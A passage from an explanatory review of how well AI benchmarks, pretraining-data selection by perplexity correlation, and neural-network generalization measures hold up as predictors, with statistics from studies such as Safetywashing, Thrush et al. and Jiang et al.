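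The same six models scored between 19.1% and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Their scores on it and on GPQA Diamond have a correlation of −0.18. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored second-highest on GPQA Diamond and by far the lowest on Terminal-Bench. Six models are too few to estimate a correlation well, but a forecaster who relied on GPQA Diamond because of its strong correlations among older models would have learned almost nothing about these six.

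Saturation hides a real connection if the candidate benchmark has saturated. It can also create a false one. If the benchmarks that define the general factor have saturated, the factor measures capability poorly among the strongest models, so unsaturated benchmarks will seem to share a special skill, as in the example where an imperfect measure left a partial correlation of 0.45.

### Safety benchmarks and general capability

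Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the safety of AI systems mostly measure general capability. If they do, a developer can present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. The researchers calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from the first principal component of the models' results on 12 standard benchmarks. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the results on each safety benchmark, with higher results meaning safer.

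| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | People's preferences between answers | 0.62 |
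| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so several of the safety benchmarks were as closely correlated with general capability as the capability benchmarks were. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks these would be, and recommend that every new one report its correlation with capability. Small changes in definition had a large effect on the correlation. For example, two measures of how well a model judges its own certainty had correlations of 0.20 and 0.96 with accuracy.

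The safetywashing paper counts any correlation with capability below 0.4 as low, including negative ones. This makes sense for detecting safetywashing, since greater capability does little or nothing to raise scores on those benchmarks. But capability predicts sycophancy about as well as it predicts preferences in Chatbot Arena, in the opposite direction. The individual correlations are also imprecise. With 26 independent models, a correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

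Two studies from 2026 separate the influences further by analysing answers to individual questions. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* used results from 100 models on 16 benchmarks and found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, without using any labels for the benchmarks. Most tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests correlated with the safety dimension at about 0.9 in absolute value. BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and almost not at all with safety. ToxiGen was only weakly related to either, as expected for a nearly saturated benchmark with an average score of 92%. Ai2 cautions that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. Ten of the 16 came from its own safety suite, which made a safety dimension likely to appear.

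*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three dimensions: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling harm that depends on context. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench ranked the models in nearly the same order, so averaging them counts one trait twice. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises models for refusing harmless requests.

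### What a screened benchmark should have to beat

A benchmark chosen by a search should improve on a forecast that uses general capability alone. A fair test has four steps:

1. Calculate general capability from benchmarks other than the target and the candidates.
2. Using only older models, choose the best candidate and fit two equations, one that predicts the target from general capability and one that also uses the chosen benchmark.
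3. Fix both equations, and apply them to later models from families that played no part in the search.
4. Compare the errors, counting each new family once.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, is a convenient measure of general capability, but a researcher would need to recalculate it without the benchmarks under test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) found that such a combined score predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks, which explained a median of 62% of the variation. A few single benchmarks explained more than the combined score, but they had at most 13 models in common with METR's data. With so few models, a benchmark that really explains 62% will appear to explain more than 80% about one time in seven.

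The test also needs many new families. For 80% power, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.5 takes about 30 families, and detecting one of 0.21 takes about 175. The preregistered test by Ruan and colleagues had only eight.

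## Screening predictors when new models can be trained to check them

In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) ran a search about a quarter the size of Caldwell and colleagues' search, then trained new language models to check the result. They measured how well 90 existing models predicted text from 9,841 websites, correlated the results for each website with the models' benchmark scores, and chose training text from the websites with the highest correlations. Models trained on this text did better than models trained on randomly chosen text, except when other filters had already cleaned the text thoroughly.

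### From correlations to training text

Developers can collect far more web text than they can train on, so they have to choose. The direct way to find out which text helps is to train many models on different mixtures and compare them. Thrush and colleagues estimate that this can cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for a benchmark as hard as MMLU.

Their cheaper method uses models that other people have already trained. The training data of these models is often secret, but anyone can measure the loss of an open model on a given text. If the models with a low loss on a website also tend to do well on a benchmark, then training on that website may improve the benchmark score. The method has five steps:

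1. Take 25 pages from each website and measure each model's average loss on them.
2. Calculate a correlation between the models' losses on each website and their errors on the benchmark.
3. Sort the websites from the highest correlation to the lowest.
4. Starting at the top, take all the text from each website once, until there is enough for training.
5. Train a simple classifier to tell pages on the selected websites from other pages, and use it to pick individual pages from the whole collection.

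The correlation for website j is

γ_j = sum over all pairs of models k and l of sign(y_k − y_l) × (rank of x_kj − rank of x_lj)

where y is a model's error on the benchmark and x is its loss on the website. A pair adds to the total if the model with the larger error also has the larger loss, and it adds more if the two losses are far apart in the ranking. Ranks prevent a single model with an extreme loss from dominating the result.

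### What the theory assumes

Thrush and colleagues justify this formula with a single-index model, in which one weighted sum of the losses determines the benchmark error:

y = f(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_D x_D + ε)

D is the number of websites, θ_j is the weight of website j, ε is random noise, and f can be any increasing function. They assume that the losses on different websites are independent of one another and normally distributed. If the noise is also normal, with variance σ², and the squares of the weights add up to 1, the average contribution of a pair of models to γ_j, with ranks scaled to run from 0 to 1, is

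(2/π) × arcsin(θ_j / (2√(1 + σ²)))

This increases with θ_j, so with enough models, ranking the websites by correlation gives the right order. A second result is that, if no weight is negative, a model that minimises its average loss on text sampled in proportion to the weights also minimises its expected benchmark error.

Losses on real websites are far from independent. In the formula above, the correlation is at most 1/3, which it reaches when one website determines the benchmark error exactly. In a later collection of 9,952 websites, Thrush and colleagues found values between 0.23 and 0.33, with the vast majority above 0.29. For normal data, 0.29 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.88. If the losses were independent, the squares of their ordinary correlations with the benchmark error could add up to at most 1, but in this collection they add up to thousands.

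Chance cannot explain correlations this high. With 90 independent models, the best of 9,952 unrelated websites would typically have an ordinary correlation of about 0.40, and with only 20 models, about 0.76. As with pairs of benchmarks, the correlations come from general capability, because a better model predicts almost all text better. The average loss over all the websites, which requires no search, accounted for 75 to 92% of the variation in benchmark performance among models left out of the fit. The selected websites accounted for 78 to 93%. They beat the average on seven of eight benchmarks, which Thrush and colleagues report as significant (p = 0.035). But five of the eight benchmarks are versions of one test in different languages, so the eight comparisons are not independent.

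When losses on different websites are related, a website's correlation reflects the weights of similar websites as well as its own. A website with no weight can therefore rank above one that has weight. The models are not independent either. Their losses cluster by family, and many of the 90 are partly trained versions of one Pythia model.

The theory also assumes that a relation across existing models will hold for a new model trained on the selected text. Existing models differ in size, design and length of training, and any of these differences could produce the correlation. Thrush and colleagues could test this assumption directly by training the new model.

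### The training runs

They first trained models with 160 million parameters, each on 3.2 billion tokens (words or parts of words), changing only how they selected the text. They tuned the training settings on randomly selected text, which if anything favoured random selection over their own method. Three of the eight benchmarks tested science and everyday physical knowledge, and the other five were versions of LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word, in different languages.

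One rival, DSIR, selects text that shares word sequences with the benchmark. The strongest rival was a hand-built classifier that prefers text resembling good answers to questions. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten methods that need much more compute. The correlation method had an average rank of 1.75 over the eight benchmarks, compared with 3.75 for random text and 4.5 for DSIR. The hand-built classifier averaged 3.75 with its usual English filter, which was a serious handicap because half the benchmarks are in other languages. With a filter set by hand to match each benchmark's language, it averaged 1.375, narrowly beating the correlation method.

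Thrush and colleagues tried several versions of their method at this size, so its best results could slightly overstate how well it works. But the first version of their paper included a plan for a larger test on 22 new benchmarks, using text they had never trained on. They later ran this test with 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 28.8 billion tokens, and added some smaller models that were not in the plan.

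| Largest model | Text and benchmarks | Rival | Result for the correlation method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 million | First collection, 8 benchmarks | Random text, DSIR | Won |
| 160 million | First collection, 8 benchmarks | Hand-built classifier, matched to each language | Narrowly lost |
| 410 million | First collection, 8 benchmarks | Random text | Won on 7 of 8 |
| 1.4 billion | Raw web text, 22 benchmarks | Hand-built classifier | Won |
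| 1.4 billion | Raw web text, LAMBADA in 4 languages | Hand-built classifier | Won |
| 1.4 billion | Heavily filtered text, 22 benchmarks | Hand-built classifier | About equal, with no benefit from selection |

On raw text, the advantage grew with model size. There was no benefit on filtered text, which the researchers say they could have predicted because the correlations of its websites were all so similar. Their main departure from the plan was to use their own training and testing code, because the planned code was hard to run on their computers.

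Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) found similarly small gains on cleaned text. In *Predictive Data Selection*, they compared the method with their own, using models with 1 billion parameters. The average score on seven benchmarks was 28.1 with random text, 28.6 with whole websites chosen by correlation, and 29.3 with the added classifier. It was 31.2 with the hand-built classifier and 33.4 with their own method.

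Their method scores individual documents and uses only six models, all from the first two generations of Llama. It had failed to beat randomly chosen text in early trials with models from several families, so they chose this design partly based on its results. The method also beat randomly chosen text on a different collection of text and with models of 3 billion parameters, where it scored 39.5 compared with 34.7.

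### Why many wrong choices do little harm

If a climate scientist picks one predictor from a search, the whole estimate of ECS depends on it, whereas a developer choosing 2,000 websites only needs them to be good on average.

Suppose the measured scores of the 9,841 websites have a correlation of just 0.3 with the websites' true usefulness for training. If both are normally distributed, about a third of the websites in the top fifth by score will be less useful than average. The selected websites will still average 0.42 standard deviations above the mean in usefulness, and with about 2,000 of them, luck will barely change that average. A false discovery rate of a third would be unacceptable in a list of scientific findings, but here a bad choice only takes up space that better text could have filled.

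Shum and colleagues' method is an extreme case. It uses six models and gives a document a perfect score if its losses rank them in the order of their benchmark scores. A document whose losses were unrelated to those scores would have a 1 in 720 chance of a perfect score, so 900,000 such documents would produce about 1,250 of them. The evidence for any single document is therefore very weak, but the 200,000 highest-scoring documents were good enough to train a useful classifier.

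Errors average out only if they are largely unrelated. If the same bias affects thousands of websites, selecting more of them doesn't help. Thrush and colleagues calculated what their method would choose for the Spanish version of LAMBADA from a collection five times as large. The selection was 53% French and only 37% Spanish, probably because models trained on several languages do well in both, so low loss on French text predicts good performance in Spanish. French text is unlikely to be better training material than Spanish text for a Spanish test.

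### What the runs show about single websites

The training runs are experiments, so they provide causal evidence, which testing a predictor on new climate models cannot. Thrush and colleagues changed only the training text, so the selected text must have caused the improvement, apart from random variation between runs. They also found that text selected for one benchmark usually helped most on that benchmark, which suggests that the correlations reflect more than how well the text is written.

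But each run tests the whole selection at once, including the classifier's choice of pages, so it gives almost no evidence about whether a particular website helped. The ten websites with the highest correlations for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, include sites for an optometrist and an animal hospital. For SciQ, another science test, they include a wedding site. Half of the top ten for Spanish LAMBADA are also in the top ten for French.

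Testing a single website would take too many training runs to be practical. Suppose a selection of 2,000 websites raises a benchmark score by 3 points, and each website contributes an equal 0.0015 points. If scores vary between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, detecting one website's effect with 80% power would take about 3.5 million runs, half with the website and half without. Researchers could realistically test large groups of websites, for example by removing all the medical ones.

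The same kind of test could check other correlations across language models. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) related the design and training data of 92 open models to their scores on 12 benchmarks. Adding these features to model size and amount of training text improved predictions of the scores by 3 to 28%. The paper found that models trained on a larger share of web text tended to be less truthful, and that a share of 15 to 25% code balanced language and coding skills. A developer could test either finding by training a few models that differ only in their share of web text or code.

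*DataDecide* (2025) tested how well small models predict which training data will be best for a model with 1 billion parameters. Predictions for MMLU and ARC required much less computation than those for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Some benchmarks, such as SocialIQA, were hard to predict at every size, so a successful check on small models is weaker evidence on those benchmarks.

### An earlier search with thousands of trained networks

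Researchers had already used new training runs to screen predictors of the generalization gap, the difference between a neural network's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Many proposed predictors use only the trained network and its training data. One, sharpness, measures how much small changes to the network's weights increase its error.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared about 40 generalization measures. They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, learning rate and batch size, and trained an image classifier for every combination, 2,187 in all. Repeated runs and a second set of images brought the total to more than 10,000.

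Across 2,187 independent networks, chance correlations are tiny; the best of 40 unrelated measures would typically have a rank correlation of about 0.03 with the gap. The bigger danger is that one setting affects both the measure and the gap. Jiang and colleagues considered a measure that tracks a network's depth perfectly and is otherwise random. In their data, it would have a rank correlation of 0.36 with the gap.

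They therefore compared networks that differed in only one setting, calculated the rank correlation within each small group, and averaged the results. The imaginary depth measure's score dropped to 0.11. One version of sharpness scored highest, at 0.52. A measure from a well-known theoretical bound, based on the spectral norms of the network's layers, scored −0.43, so it tended to rank the networks in the wrong order.

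Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that an average can hide complete failures. They took pairs of settings that differed in one respect, trained ten networks for each setting, and checked whether each measure predicted which networks would have the larger generalization gap. Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time for at least one change of settings.

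Searching for the worst case among many can also turn up a bad result by chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation here. Ten networks on each side give 100 comparisons. If all of them counted, a measure with no information would get every one wrong at most about once in 185,000 tries. Dziugaite and colleagues, however, discarded comparisons where the difference in the gap was too small to distinguish from noise. For changes in network width, this left only 328 of 4,000 pairs of settings.

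This standard is strict, because a measure can fail badly in one case and still be useful in most. For example, most of the measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data, but none was reliable for changes in depth or width. Someone who knows which setting will change can still use a measure that works for that setting.

Later work has found more failures of this kind. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, studied the path norm, a measure of the size of a network's weights that did fairly well in the 2019 comparison. They added increasing numbers of wrong labels to the training data, which makes a network less accurate on new images. A tenfold change in the learning rate reversed the path norm's response to the wrong labels. Another leading measure was more stable but gave nearly the same values for three sets of images that differed greatly in difficulty.

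Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested whether measures that work on clean images also work on blurred or otherwise altered ones. Often they did not, and some measures that were weak on clean images were more useful on altered ones. They also used each measure to choose a network, which is closer to what a developer needs than calculating a correlation. For this test, they kept only networks whose training loss was below a threshold they had not fixed in advance. They therefore repeated the analysis with other thresholds and with none, and describe the rankings as exploratory.
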